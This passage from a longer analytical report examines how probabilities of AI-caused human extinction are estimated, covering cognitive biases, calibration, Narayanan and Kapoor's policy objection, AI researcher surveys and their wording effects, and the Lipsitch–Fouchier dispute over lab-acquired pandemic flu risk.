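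**Anchoring.** People's estimates can shift towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and then asked what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Anchoring is one of the most secure findings in psychology. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein and colleagues tested four other anchoring problems on samples from many laboratories and found strong effects in all four. Well-known estimates of AI risk cluster between 10% and 25%, so anyone in that field who now tries to form an independent view has already seen numbers that could influence it.

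**Overconfidence.** Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answers to factual questions. Of 1,000 true answers, 426 fell outside the ranges, when about 20 should have. Experts make the same mistake. In 1976 seven prominent engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges contained it. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128.

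Later work confirmed that people's ranges are usually too narrow, but showed that the size of the error depends on the task. In *Subjective Probability Intervals*, Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004) found that people were much less overconfident when they judged how likely a given range was to contain the answer than when they had to produce a range themselves.

**Conjunction and unpacking.** Adding detail to a story can make it seem more probable, although an added condition can never raise its probability. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. The average estimate was 0.14%. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. That average was 0.47%,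 more than three times as high, even though the second event is a special case of the first. Psychologists have reproduced this error many times, though it is less common when they ask about frequencies, such as how many people out of 100 fit a description.

Splitting an event into parts can also raise its estimated probability. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that students attributed 58% of all deaths to natural causes. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the estimates added up to 73%. The effect is reliable when people judge each part separately, but listing examples within one question does not always produce it. Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that listing unusual examples can lower the estimate. Someone who has thought through ten ways AI could kill everyone, and only one way that things go well, may therefore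 give a higher figure than someone who did the reverse. The wording of a survey question can have similar effects.

**Scope neglect.** William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Critics noted that the survey described the largest number as about 2% of the bird population, which made the differences look small. Many later surveys found that people pay more to prevent more harm, but the increase is often far less than proportional. Scope neglect affects how much people care about an outcome, not how probable they think it is. It can still distort an estimate if the person making it fails to distinguish a disaster that kills a billion people from one that kills everyone, and readers of the estimate can make the same mistake.

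None of this shows whether Hubinger's figure is too high or too low. Woocher (2008), in *The Effects of Cognitive Biases on Early Warning*, reviewed similar research for analysts who warn of violent conflict and concluded that they will tend to overestimate the risk. But those analysts study events that have happened many times, and the flood research suggests that people underestimate the risk of events that have not. Yudkowsky also warns that people who learn about biases may look for them only in conclusions they dislike.

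### Incentives and social pressure

A person may also state a figure that differs from what they believe. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press "to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, according to Fortune (2026). If others stay in their jobs and keep quiet, published figures will be lower than private ones.

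There are also pressures to give a higher figure. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people read Hubinger's post as "fear marketing" from a company weeks away from selling shares to the public. His admission that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence makes that reading less plausible, because it is an odd thing to tell investors. Lambert says people at the leading AI companies work with "a religious energy" that distorts their view of technical progress. Many of them also bet on AI early and turned out to be right, which could make them too sure of their next prediction. In some groups, a high p(doom) may simply show commitment to the cause.

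Nobody has measured either pressure, so outsiders cannot work out their net effect. Asking people for estimates anonymously removes some of the pressure to please an employer or the public, but it doesn't remove the influence of the experiences and friendships that shaped their beliefs.

### What calibration training achieves

Training can reduce overconfidence. Trainees answer many questions, estimate the probability that each answer is right, and adjust after seeing how often they were right. In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found that people improved after the first round of feedback and gained little from later ones. The improvement carried over to some other tasks but not all. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), Chang and colleagues studied a four-year forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence community. Less than an hour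 of training improved accuracy scores by 6% to 11%, though it covered the use of past frequencies and common biases as well as calibration.

Good forecasters can distinguish between probabilities only a few percentage points apart. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* cites research showing that when superforecasters (people selected for their excellent forecasting records) give events a 23% chance, those events happen closer to 23% of the time than to 20%.

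All of this requires many questions with known answers, and there are none about human extinction. Even ten years of survival would be weak evidence. Suppose an observer today thinks Hubinger's 10% and a sceptic's 0.1% are equally likely to be the true ten-year risk. If humanity is still here in 2036, the probability that 10% was right falls only from 50% to about 47%. Training could teach Hubinger to give a range that reflects his uncertainty, but it can't provide the missing evidence.

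### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University think governments should not use probabilities of existential catastrophe from AI at all. They published *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in 2024, on the site now called AI as Normal Technology, and reissued it in October 2026. In a new preface, they write that estimates are no more rigorous now than in 2024. They do not accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and Narayanan advises a panel that forecasts AI progress.

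Narayanan and Kapoor first consider estimates based on past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of a group of similar drivers, known as a reference class. Choosing the class always involves some judgement, but the choice matters more when the events are less alike. For car accidents, different choices might change the estimate by 20%. For AI, people have proposed using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these provides evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

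A good theory can help scientists estimate the risk of an event that nobody has observed. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones. They can extrapolate from these to the frequency of large impacts, and use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. AI risk depends on technology and government, for which there is no comparable theory. Some researchers have estimated when AI might match the human brain's computing power, but those estimates don't show whether people would lose control of it.

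The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgement, which a forecaster might defend by pointing to a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at predicting elections carries over to AI extinction. They also argue that a forecaster's record cannot reveal a habit of exaggerating rare risks. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that the first forecaster would need on the order of a hundred million questions under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to have a 95% chance of getting the better score.

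This conclusion is too strong. Their calculation assumes the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck on ordinary questions outweighs the tiny difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, they share that luck, and under the same assumptions the test needs only about 100,000 questions with either rule. A test made up entirely of rare events needs far fewer. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events, each with a true probability of one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen. If 1% had been right, the chance of seeing none would have been 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the exaggeration would already be fairly clear. Smaller exaggerations take more questions to detect, and the first doubt remains, because forecasters who do well on other rare events may not do well on AI.

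Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons why published figures may be too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They don't discuss reasons the figures might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict others' freedom. That is a principle about government, and it doesn't show that the estimates are more often too high than too low.

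They add that some scoring rules push forecasters towards the high end of their range, because these rules give an unlimited penalty to a forecast of zero if the event happens. They are more accurate in a footnote, where they note that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the average of the probabilities they consider possible. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 50% should therefore report about 5%, far above the median of 0.1%. The average is also the right probability for a single period, so reporting it does not exaggerate the risk.

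### The replies

Defenders of numerical estimates point out that people who use vague words are making the same guess without stating it clearly. Alexander imagines an expert who has studied plans for a Mars landing and calls success by 2050 "unlikely". A space agency might act differently depending on whether she means 5% or 25%, so giving the number would help it. He also denies that a probability has to convey how much evidence supports it, because anyone who wants to know can ask.

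Alexander is right about communication, but his point does not answer Narayanan and Kapoor. They cite his essay and largely agree that people can assign probabilities to unique events. They object that when officials ask about the evidence, nobody has a good answer. Stating a guess clearly does not make it better supported, and in practice many people who hear a number do not ask what it is based on.

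Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024) goes further, accusing Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian epistemology. But the Bayesian rules mainly require a person's beliefs to be consistent with one another. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues against p(doom) on the grounds that nothing in the framework also requires the numbers to match reality. One person can consistently believe the risk is 0.01% and another that it is 90%, and a government would not know which of them to trust.

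A more practical defence is that numbers help people find out where they disagree. *In partial defence of p(doom)* describes asking employees of AI companies for their estimates. If the answer is below 1%, the author explains the basic arguments for concern, but if it is 80%, they can go straight to what the employee should do. The number only has to be roughly right for this, and the author, whose own figure is about 80%, admits to being poorly calibrated on such questions. Narayanan and Kapoor have no objection to this use, because they accept forecasts as an academic activity and as an aid to private decisions. The benefit is real, but it does not show that a government should base a law on such estimates.

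The reply that decisions imply a probability anyway does answer part of the objection. Suppose a safety rule would cost $100 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster costing $100 trillion, roughly one year of world economic output. If p is the probability of the disaster without the rule, the expected benefit exceeds the cost when:

½ × p × $100 trillion > $100 billion, or p > 0.2%

An official who weighs expected costs and benefits and rejects the rule as too expensive is treating p as less than 0.2%, even if no one states a number. Narayanan and Kapoor also make implicit judgements about the risk. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist with a p(doom) of 15%, they remarked that this was about a thousand times more than they would call optimistic, which implies a limit near 0.015%. They also say that restricting AI development would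 probably increase existential risk. One reader objected in the comments that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be sure that restrictions would increase it.

So officials cannot avoid the question by ignoring the estimates. But the reply gives no reason to trust one estimate over another. In the example, Hubinger's figure would easily justify the rule, while a figure of one in a million would be far too low. The reply does make the problem easier, because the official only needs to know whether the risk is above or below 0.2%.

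Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. This approach can justify measures that impose little burden and have other benefits, such as better computer security, but it can't settle whether to adopt a burdensome measure that is only worthwhile if the risk is high. For burdensome measures, they rely on the principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Supporters of restrictions can reply that AI companies also impose a risk on people who never agreed to it, and better forecasts would not resolve this disagreement.

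In the comments, another reader raised a further problem with using a bare p(doom) for policy. An official needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, but a single figure usually mixes the risk with the policy and the risk without it. *In partial defence of p(doom)* attributes most of its 20% chance of survival to the US government stopping everyone from building superintelligence until they know how to do so safely. That figure already includes a guess about what the government will do, so the government cannot simply use it to decide what to do. Hubinger did not say what he assumed about future laws. An official could make better use of two estimates from him, one assuming a strict international treaty and one assuming no such treaty.

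## Surveys of AI researchers: what a median hides

Hubinger's figure is one person's judgement. A survey collects many, so one respondent's quirks have little effect on the result. Organisers usually summarise the answers by the median, the middle answer when all are ranked by size. In early January 2024, researchers were reported in headlines as seeing a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts. That 5% was a median, and nearly half of the researchers who answered had given 10% or more. The question also covered outcomes in which humans survive.

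### The surveys

AI Impacts, a research organisation, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth survey in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

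| Survey | Invited | Replies | Response rate | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | Half of the recent authors at two leading AI conferences | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| October 2023 | Recent authors at five leading conferences and one journal | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |
| December 2024 | Recent authors at the same six | 2,052 (1,580 after removing people invited by mistake) | 10% | 10% |

The medians are for a question about how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This is close to the definition of an existential catastrophe, and much broader than extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of the probability respondents assigned to literal extinction. The mean answer, 16.2% in 2023 and 18.3% in 2024, was higher than the median because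 a minority of very high answers raises the mean but barely affects the median.

The newest survey is much smaller. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had worked on AI papers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30% found it very plausible that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% somewhat plausible, and 8% not at all plausible. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), a November report on what appears to be the same poll, adds that more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

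These results can't be used to update the AI Impacts medians. "Somewhat plausible" could mean 2% to one researcher and 40% to another, and a "major risk to humanity" may never become a catastrophe. With only 103 respondents, the 30% figure also has a margin of about nine percentage points either way from sampling error alone.

### What the median leaves out

Two groups of five researchers can have the same median and very different views:

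- 4%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 6% (median 5%, mean 5%)
- 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 30%, 90% (median 5%, mean 25%)

AI researchers are much more like the second group. The commentator Richard Hanania reports that in the December 2024 survey a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. He also reproduces a 2022 chart in which experts' probabilities of extinction by 2100 range from 0.1% to 100%, spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. If the spread were exactly even, a third of the experts would be below 1%, a third between 1% and 10%, and a third above 10%, with a median of about 3% and a mean of about 14%. Hanania concludes that the field cannot agree on anything, which leaves an outsider with no consensus to defer to.

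For some decisions, the disagreement matters less than it seems. The $100 billion safety rule discussed earlier was worth its cost if the probability of disaster was above 0.2%, and about three quarters of the 2024 respondents gave at least 1%. A reader needs the spread of answers to work this out.

A median can also misrepresent change over time, because people answer in round numbers. In 2023, 47% of those who answered the main question gave a probability of at least 10%, so the median fell below 10%, at 5%. In 2024, the share was 51% for the main question and two variants combined, and the median was 10%. The median doubled, although the share answering at least 10% rose by only four percentage points and the mean rose by two.

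Between 2022 and 2023, the median probability that researchers gave to "extremely bad" long-run effects of AI stayed at 5%. But the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

Publishing the whole distribution would solve these problems, but it wouldn't show how confident each respondent was, because AI Impacts asks for a single probability. The spread of answers measures how much respondents disagree, which may be more or less than each should doubt their own answer.

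### Why medians do not multiply

Surveyors sometimes split a question into parts, asking how likely advanced AI is to arrive and how likely it is to cause extinction if it does. Each researcher can multiply their own two answers, but multiplying the two medians can mislead, as mentioned earlier. Suppose three researchers give these answers:

| Researcher | AI arrives | Case 1: extinction if it arrives | Case 1: overall | Case 2: extinction if it arrives | Case 2: overall |
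|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 10% | 9% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Ben | 50% | 40% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Chloe | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 10% | 1% |
| **Median** | **50%** | **10%** | **9%** | **10%** | **1%** |

In both cases the medians of the two parts are 50% and 10%, which multiply to 5%. The median of the researchers' overall estimates is 9% in one case and 1% in the other, only because Ana and Chloe have swapped their answers about extinction. Published medians do not show which answers came from the same researcher, so readers cannot calculate the median overall estimate from them.

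Multiplying means is less misleading here, but it can still give the wrong overall estimate. The two mean answers, 50% and 17%, multiply to 8.5%, while the mean overall estimate is 9.7% in the first case and 7.3% in the second. The product of the means equals the mean overall estimate only when the two sets of answers are uncorrelated, as they are when an analyst simulates each quantity from its own independent distribution. Survey researchers can avoid the problem by asking directly about the whole event, as AI Impacts does, or by multiplying each person's answers before summarising them.

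### The effects of wording

AI Impacts gives randomly chosen groups different versions of a question. This is an advantage over a single judge's estimate, because any large difference between the groups' answers must come from the wording. The table shows four questions from 2023. Each respondent received one of the first three and the last.

| Question | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
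| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| The long-run effect of human-level AI is extremely bad, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than all of them together, yet its median estimate was twice as high. This is weak evidence of the conjunction error described earlier, because the shares of researchers giving at least 10% differ by only four points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

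The last question produced a clearer anomaly. Its mean answer was 9%, against 16.2% for the general question. The first figure should if anything be higher, because the last question covered any extremely bad outcome and took human-level AI as given. The format may be responsible, because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". Those with little idea of the answer may drift towards an even split, which is 20% for each of five outcomes but 50% for a yes-or-no question. Some may also not have counted disempowerment as extremely bad.

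Wording had a much larger effect on forecasts of when AI will arrive. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the dates should be close. In 2023 the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. In 2024 the dates were 2042 and 2098. Grace and colleagues do not know why the gap is so large. Only the occupations group had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and only the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

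Even the format of a question changed the answers. Some researchers gave the year by which an event would have a 50% chance of happening, and others gave the probability that it would happen within 10, 20 or 40 years. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first format and 34 with the second. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that the combined dates also depend on the analysts, who have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then choose how to merge the curves.

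Portfolio describes a different survey, which asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern. Only 3% named existential risk. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, since someone can give catastrophe a 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation, but it lets campaigners on either side cite a survey that seems to support them.

### Five per cent or one in 15 million

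The most extreme effect of this kind appears in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the Forecasting Research Institute's main report on its 2022 forecasting tournament. Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college-educated members of the public for the probability of extinction from AI. When they asked in the usual way, the median answer was about 5%. The median fell to about 1 in 15 million when they first gave examples of improbable events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X".

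The first median is 750,000 times the second, and switching between them would reverse the decision about the $100 billion safety rule. The second is also one-fiftieth of the probability in the lightning example.

At least two explanations are possible. A box for a percentage may lead people to enter whole numbers between 0 and 100, so that those who mean "almost impossible" write something far too high. Or the lightning example may anchor people to lower answers. The alternative version changed both the examples and the answer format, so the comparison cannot separate these explanations. It also cannot show which median is closer to the truth, but it does show that many members of the public had no stable probability in mind.

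Grace doubts that the result undermines the surveys of researchers. In the AI Impacts document, she argues that someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% but feels they must enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers also answered 10% or 50%, which are hard to explain as attempts to express a tiny number. If seeing examples of rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, researchers who had thought about the subject for longer should have given lower answers, but theirs were similar or somewhat higher. She knew of no other experiment that had found such an effect.

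Her first argument is weaker than it looks, because members of the public could also have entered 0 or 1, and their median was still 5% until the format changed. The format may affect the opinion people form on the spot as well as how they write it down. Her other arguments are stronger, and researchers have far more practice with small numbers than most people, so it is reasonable to expect a smaller effect among them. Measuring how much smaller would require giving a random half of them the "1 in X" version.

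### Who answers

In 2023, 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not reply. Among those who did, 47% put the risk at 10% or higher. The share among everyone contacted would be 7% if all the nonrespondents put the risk below 10%, and 92% if they all put it at 10% or higher. Neither extreme is likely, but a moderate bias in who replied would also matter. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or higher were twice as likely to reply as the rest, their share of everyone contacted would be only 31%.

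An experiment with self-selection appears in *Views on AI Existential Risk*, though its organisers did not design it as one.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean estimate of 50.5% among people who chose to attend an event on the subject at Harvard University, against 16.2% among the AI researchers, who were asked nearly the same question. Self-selection probably explains only part of the difference. The attendees were not AI researchers, chose from ranges instead of typing a number, saw a question with the added word "unimpeded", and answered more than two years later.

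AI Impacts tried to prevent this kind of bias. It wrote to every author it could find, described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", sent several reminders and paid each respondent $50. It also looked for bias in several ways:

- **Comparing people who replied with people who did not.** Using public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, Grace and colleagues found that people working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents. Women and highly cited researchers were also less likely to reply. Most of these characteristics had no clear link to opinions about AI.
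- **Looking for people who gave up.** About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, and questions were skipped rarely.

- **Setting aside the most interested.** Only about 10% of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about the subject little or very little, the median was still 5%.
- **Varying the invitation.** In 2022 Grace sent invitations under different logos, including that of an institute known for warning about AI. The response rates were similar, though she notes that this was not a careful experiment.

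The result for people with little interest is the most informative, because it makes it hard to argue that the median was 5% because worried researchers replied in large numbers. It is weaker evidence about the mean or the upper quarter of answers, which a small group can affect much more. It is also uncomfortable that people who could barely remember considering the question had the same median answer as everyone else.

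Comparing the public characteristics of respondents and non-respondents cannot rule out a difference in their opinions, since two researchers of the same age, country and employer may still disagree. A stronger test, which Grace suggests, would be to offer some people much more than $50 to respond. If the extra money brought in reluctant researchers and they gave lower estimates, the usual sample would be biased upwards.

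Staff at leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in surveys that sample published authors, because these companies publish less than they used to. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes twelve published interviews with current and former staff of such companies, one of whom put the chance of extinction at about half. These interviews do not fill the gap, because Palisade Research, which organised them, found participants through its own contacts and acknowledges that the group is not representative.

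### When averaging removes error

Averaging cancels independent mistakes but not shared ones, and even a modest correlation between people's errors makes a large difference. If *s* is the typical error of one person, *n* the number of people and *r* the correlation between any two people's errors, the typical error of their mean is:

s × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r)

Suppose each person's estimate is typically wrong by 10 percentage points. With 1,500 people and independent errors, the mean is typically wrong by about 0.3 points. If the correlation between people's errors is 0.2, the mean is typically wrong by about 4.5 points, the same as the mean of five people with independent errors. Adding another 10,000 respondents would make almost no difference.

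AI researchers belong to one professional community, so their errors are probably correlated, even though they answer separately rather than exchanging reasons and revising their answers, as members of some panels do. Everyone who receives a question is also influenced by the same wording, so surveying more people would not remove the 17-year gap between the two ways of asking when AI will arrive.

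Grace and colleagues acknowledge that such effects are evidence against the accuracy of the combined forecasts, but note that averages of many poor guesses have been fairly accurate in other fields. Researchers in those fields could usually check the average against a known answer, which is impossible for extinction.

A confidence interval shows how much the result might change if the surveyors asked the same question of another random sample of the same kind of respondents, so it does not include that error either. The interval around the forecast for human-level AI narrowed in 2023, which Grace and colleagues attributed to a larger sample, not to greater agreement among researchers.

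The 2024 survey shows the difference between uncertainty about the median and disagreement among researchers. With 1,489 answers, a 95% confidence interval for the median runs roughly from the 47th percentile of answers to the 53rd. The middle half of the researchers, from the 25th percentile to the 75th, gave answers from 1% to 25%. Four times as many respondents would halve the width of the confidence interval in percentiles, but the range of the middle half would stay about the same.

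## Laboratory-made pandemic flu: one model, two answers ten million times apart

AI Impacts asks researchers about a whole catastrophe at once. Analysts who have accident records can instead break a catastrophe into steps, estimate each step and multiply the estimates. Beard and colleagues rated simple models of this kind Low for handling uncertainty. One of their examples is a dispute about bird flu, in which two papers used the same model and reached answers that differed by a factor of more than ten million.

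H5N1 bird flu has killed roughly 60% of the people with confirmed infections, but it does not spread easily between people. In 2012 the virologist Ron Fouchier of Erasmus MC in Rotterdam and a separate team under Yoshihiro Kawaoka published experiments that made bird flu viruses spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Supporters hoped to learn which mutations to look for in wild viruses. Critics feared that a laboratory worker would catch an altered virus and start a pandemic. In autumn 2014 the US government paused new funding for such work while it assessed the risks.

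### The two calculations

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and offered a rough calculation. They used US records on "select agents", the pathogens and toxins the government regulates most strictly. From 2004 to 2010, laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second highest of four, reported four infections among their workers. All the laboratories registered for select agents operated for a combined 2,044 years. In simple models, one worker infected with a transmissible flu has a 5% to 60% chance of setting off global spread.

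- Infection: 4 ÷ 2,044 ≈ 0.2% per laboratory per year
- Pandemic, low end: 0.2% × 5% = 0.01% per laboratory per year
- Pandemic, high end: 0.2% × 60% ≈ 0.1% per laboratory per year

They also estimated deaths, assuming that a new strain would infect 24% to 38% of the world's population (then about 7 billion), as past flu pandemics had, and kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. These inputs give 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. (The paper gives 2 million to 1.4 billion, but the lower figure looks like a misprint, because the paper's expected death toll is consistent with about 20 million.) Only the upper part of this range meets the common threshold for a global catastrophe, which is the death of 10% of all people. Even if 38% of people caught the virus, it would have to kill more than a quarter of them to reach that threshold.

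In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier (2015) redid the calculation for his own laboratory. The records covered 70,000 person-years of access to select agents and included no viral infections, so he put the infection rate below 1 in 70,000 per person per year. He then lowered his risk estimate further for each safeguard. The table breaks down the difference between the two estimates.

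| What Fouchier changed | Basis | Divides the risk by |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced four infections with "fewer than one" | No viral infections in the US records | 4 |
| Counted 10 workers instead of the average of 34 | Size of his laboratory | 3.4 |
| Extra equipment, training and working in pairs | His assumption | 10 |
| Vaccination of workers | 65% efficacy in healthy adults | 2.9 |
| Antiviral drugs after any possible exposure | 80% efficacy | 5 |
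| Infected workers give off less virus | His assumption, citing research on vaccines and drugs | 100 |
| Quarantine | One contact or none, instead of about 100 | 100 |
| The virus is less transmissible than pandemic flu | Ferret experiments, with an assumed size | 2 |
| **All changes together** | | **about 40 million** |

The first five changes reduce the chance of an infection in his laboratory to less than one in a million per year. The other three reduce the chance that an infection spreads from 5–60% to between 1 in 400,000 and 1 in 33,000. He multiplied the two probabilities and concluded that an infection with onward spread would happen less than once every 33 billion years.

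### Two narrow ranges

The top of each paper's range is about 12 times the bottom. The ratio is the same because both papers use a single number for every input to the probability of a pandemic except the 5% to 60% chance of spread, which Fouchier kept and scaled down. The top of his range is about 3 million times lower than the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's, so someone who read only one of the papers would not know how far apart the estimates could be.

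Even the choice between two sets of US records changes the estimate by more than the width of the printed range. Lipsitch and Inglesby repeated their calculation with data from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, whose level 3 laboratories had three infections in 634,500 hours of work. That is about 1% per full-time worker per year. For a laboratory with ten full-time workers, it is roughly 10% per year, or 50 times the rate from the select-agent records.

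Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, calculated the chance that at least one infected worker would carry a virus into the community, assuming that 30 laboratories across the field did this work for ten years. The chance is 45% with the 0.2% rate, about 6% with a rate ten times lower (his guess for laboratories with rigorous extra safeguards), and 0.03% with Fouchier's rate. Fouchier disputed the number of laboratories too, replying that only slightly more than a handful did such work.

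A range covering both papers would run from about 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 1,000 per laboratory per year. It would be useless for deciding whether to approve an experiment, but it would show that the choice of data and assumptions matters far more than the uncertainty either paper reported.

### Do past accident rates apply to a safer laboratory?

Fouchier's main argument was that average accident rates do not describe his laboratory. His staff handle viruses through gloves fixed to airtight boxes, which are kept at low pressure so that any leak draws air inwards. He also knew of no infections in a decade of flu transmission studies. Such precautions probably help, and his critics agreed that an assessment should take some account of them, but nobody had measured how much difference they make.

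In their answer, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, called his factor of 10 for extra safeguards "arbitrary". They also identified several errors that do not depend on anyone's opinion of his laboratory:

- **Zero infections do not show that the rate is below one in the number of years observed.** If the true rate were 3 in 70,000, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 70,000 years. The usual 95% upper limit is therefore 3 in 70,000, which is not much lower than the 4 in 70,000 that Fouchier set aside.
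- **He removed bacterial infections from the count but kept the years that people spent working with bacteria.** The total also included laboratories at other biosafety levels. Lipsitch and Inglesby had used it to calculate a minimum risk, and the same total cannot provide a maximum.
- **He counted some protections twice.** Many workers in the US records already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so the recorded rate partly reflects those measures.

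They added that viral infections had occurred in high-containment laboratories in several other countries, and that laboratories often fail to report infections. They thought the evidence supported a 5- to 8-fold reduction in the virus a treated worker gives off, instead of 100-fold, and only if the drugs and vaccine worked against the altered strain.

A more basic problem is that several safeguards depend on someone noticing the exposure. Rozell, in *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research* (2015), cites a simulation that put the chance of an escape going undetected at 5% to 15%. Suppose it is 10%, and quarantine cuts the risk of spread a hundredfold whenever people notice the exposure. The remaining risk is then:

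10% × 1 + 90% × 1/100 ≈ 11%

Quarantine now reduces the risk by a factor of about 9 instead of 100. Stricter quarantine would barely help, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from exposures that nobody noticed. Antiviral drugs fail in the same cases, so multiplying their full benefit by the full benefit of quarantine exaggerates the protection.

Fouchier considered unnoticed exposures unlikely because his staff monitor the equipment. But three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014 began when staff took dangerous material out of high-containment laboratories, wrongly believing it was harmless. Once material leaves a laboratory, the safeguards there cannot protect people elsewhere. In more recent experiments in mock laboratories, described in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, even experienced researchers often did not know when or where they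 had spilled something.

Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, simulated what happens after a laboratory worker catches a virus similar to the original strain of COVID-19. Without routine testing, 42% of simulations led to an outbreak of at least 50 infections. Testing workers five times a week and isolating them promptly lowered this to 12%, a 3.5-fold reduction. The simulation modeled a coronavirus rather than flu, and it did not test quarantine after a known accident, which could work much better. Still, the result suggests that a hundredfold reduction is too optimistic when nobody knows about the exposure.

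Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, accepted that the factor of 10 needed further analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some of the viruses, and that safety measures could not stop someone from deliberately taking a virus out. He rejected the CDC incidents as evidence because nobody had become infected. The absence of infections is a good reason to leave the incidents out of a count of infections, but they are still evidence about how often safeguards fail.

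None of this shows that 0.2% is the right rate for his laboratory. Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013) note in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* that the 11 infections in the US record for 2004 to 2010, at all biosafety levels, caused no deaths and no further transmission. Past rates may also be a poor guide to future ones. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* points out that safety equipment has improved over the decades, but that new laboratories are opening in places with weaker regulation.

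### Multiplying ranges or simulating them

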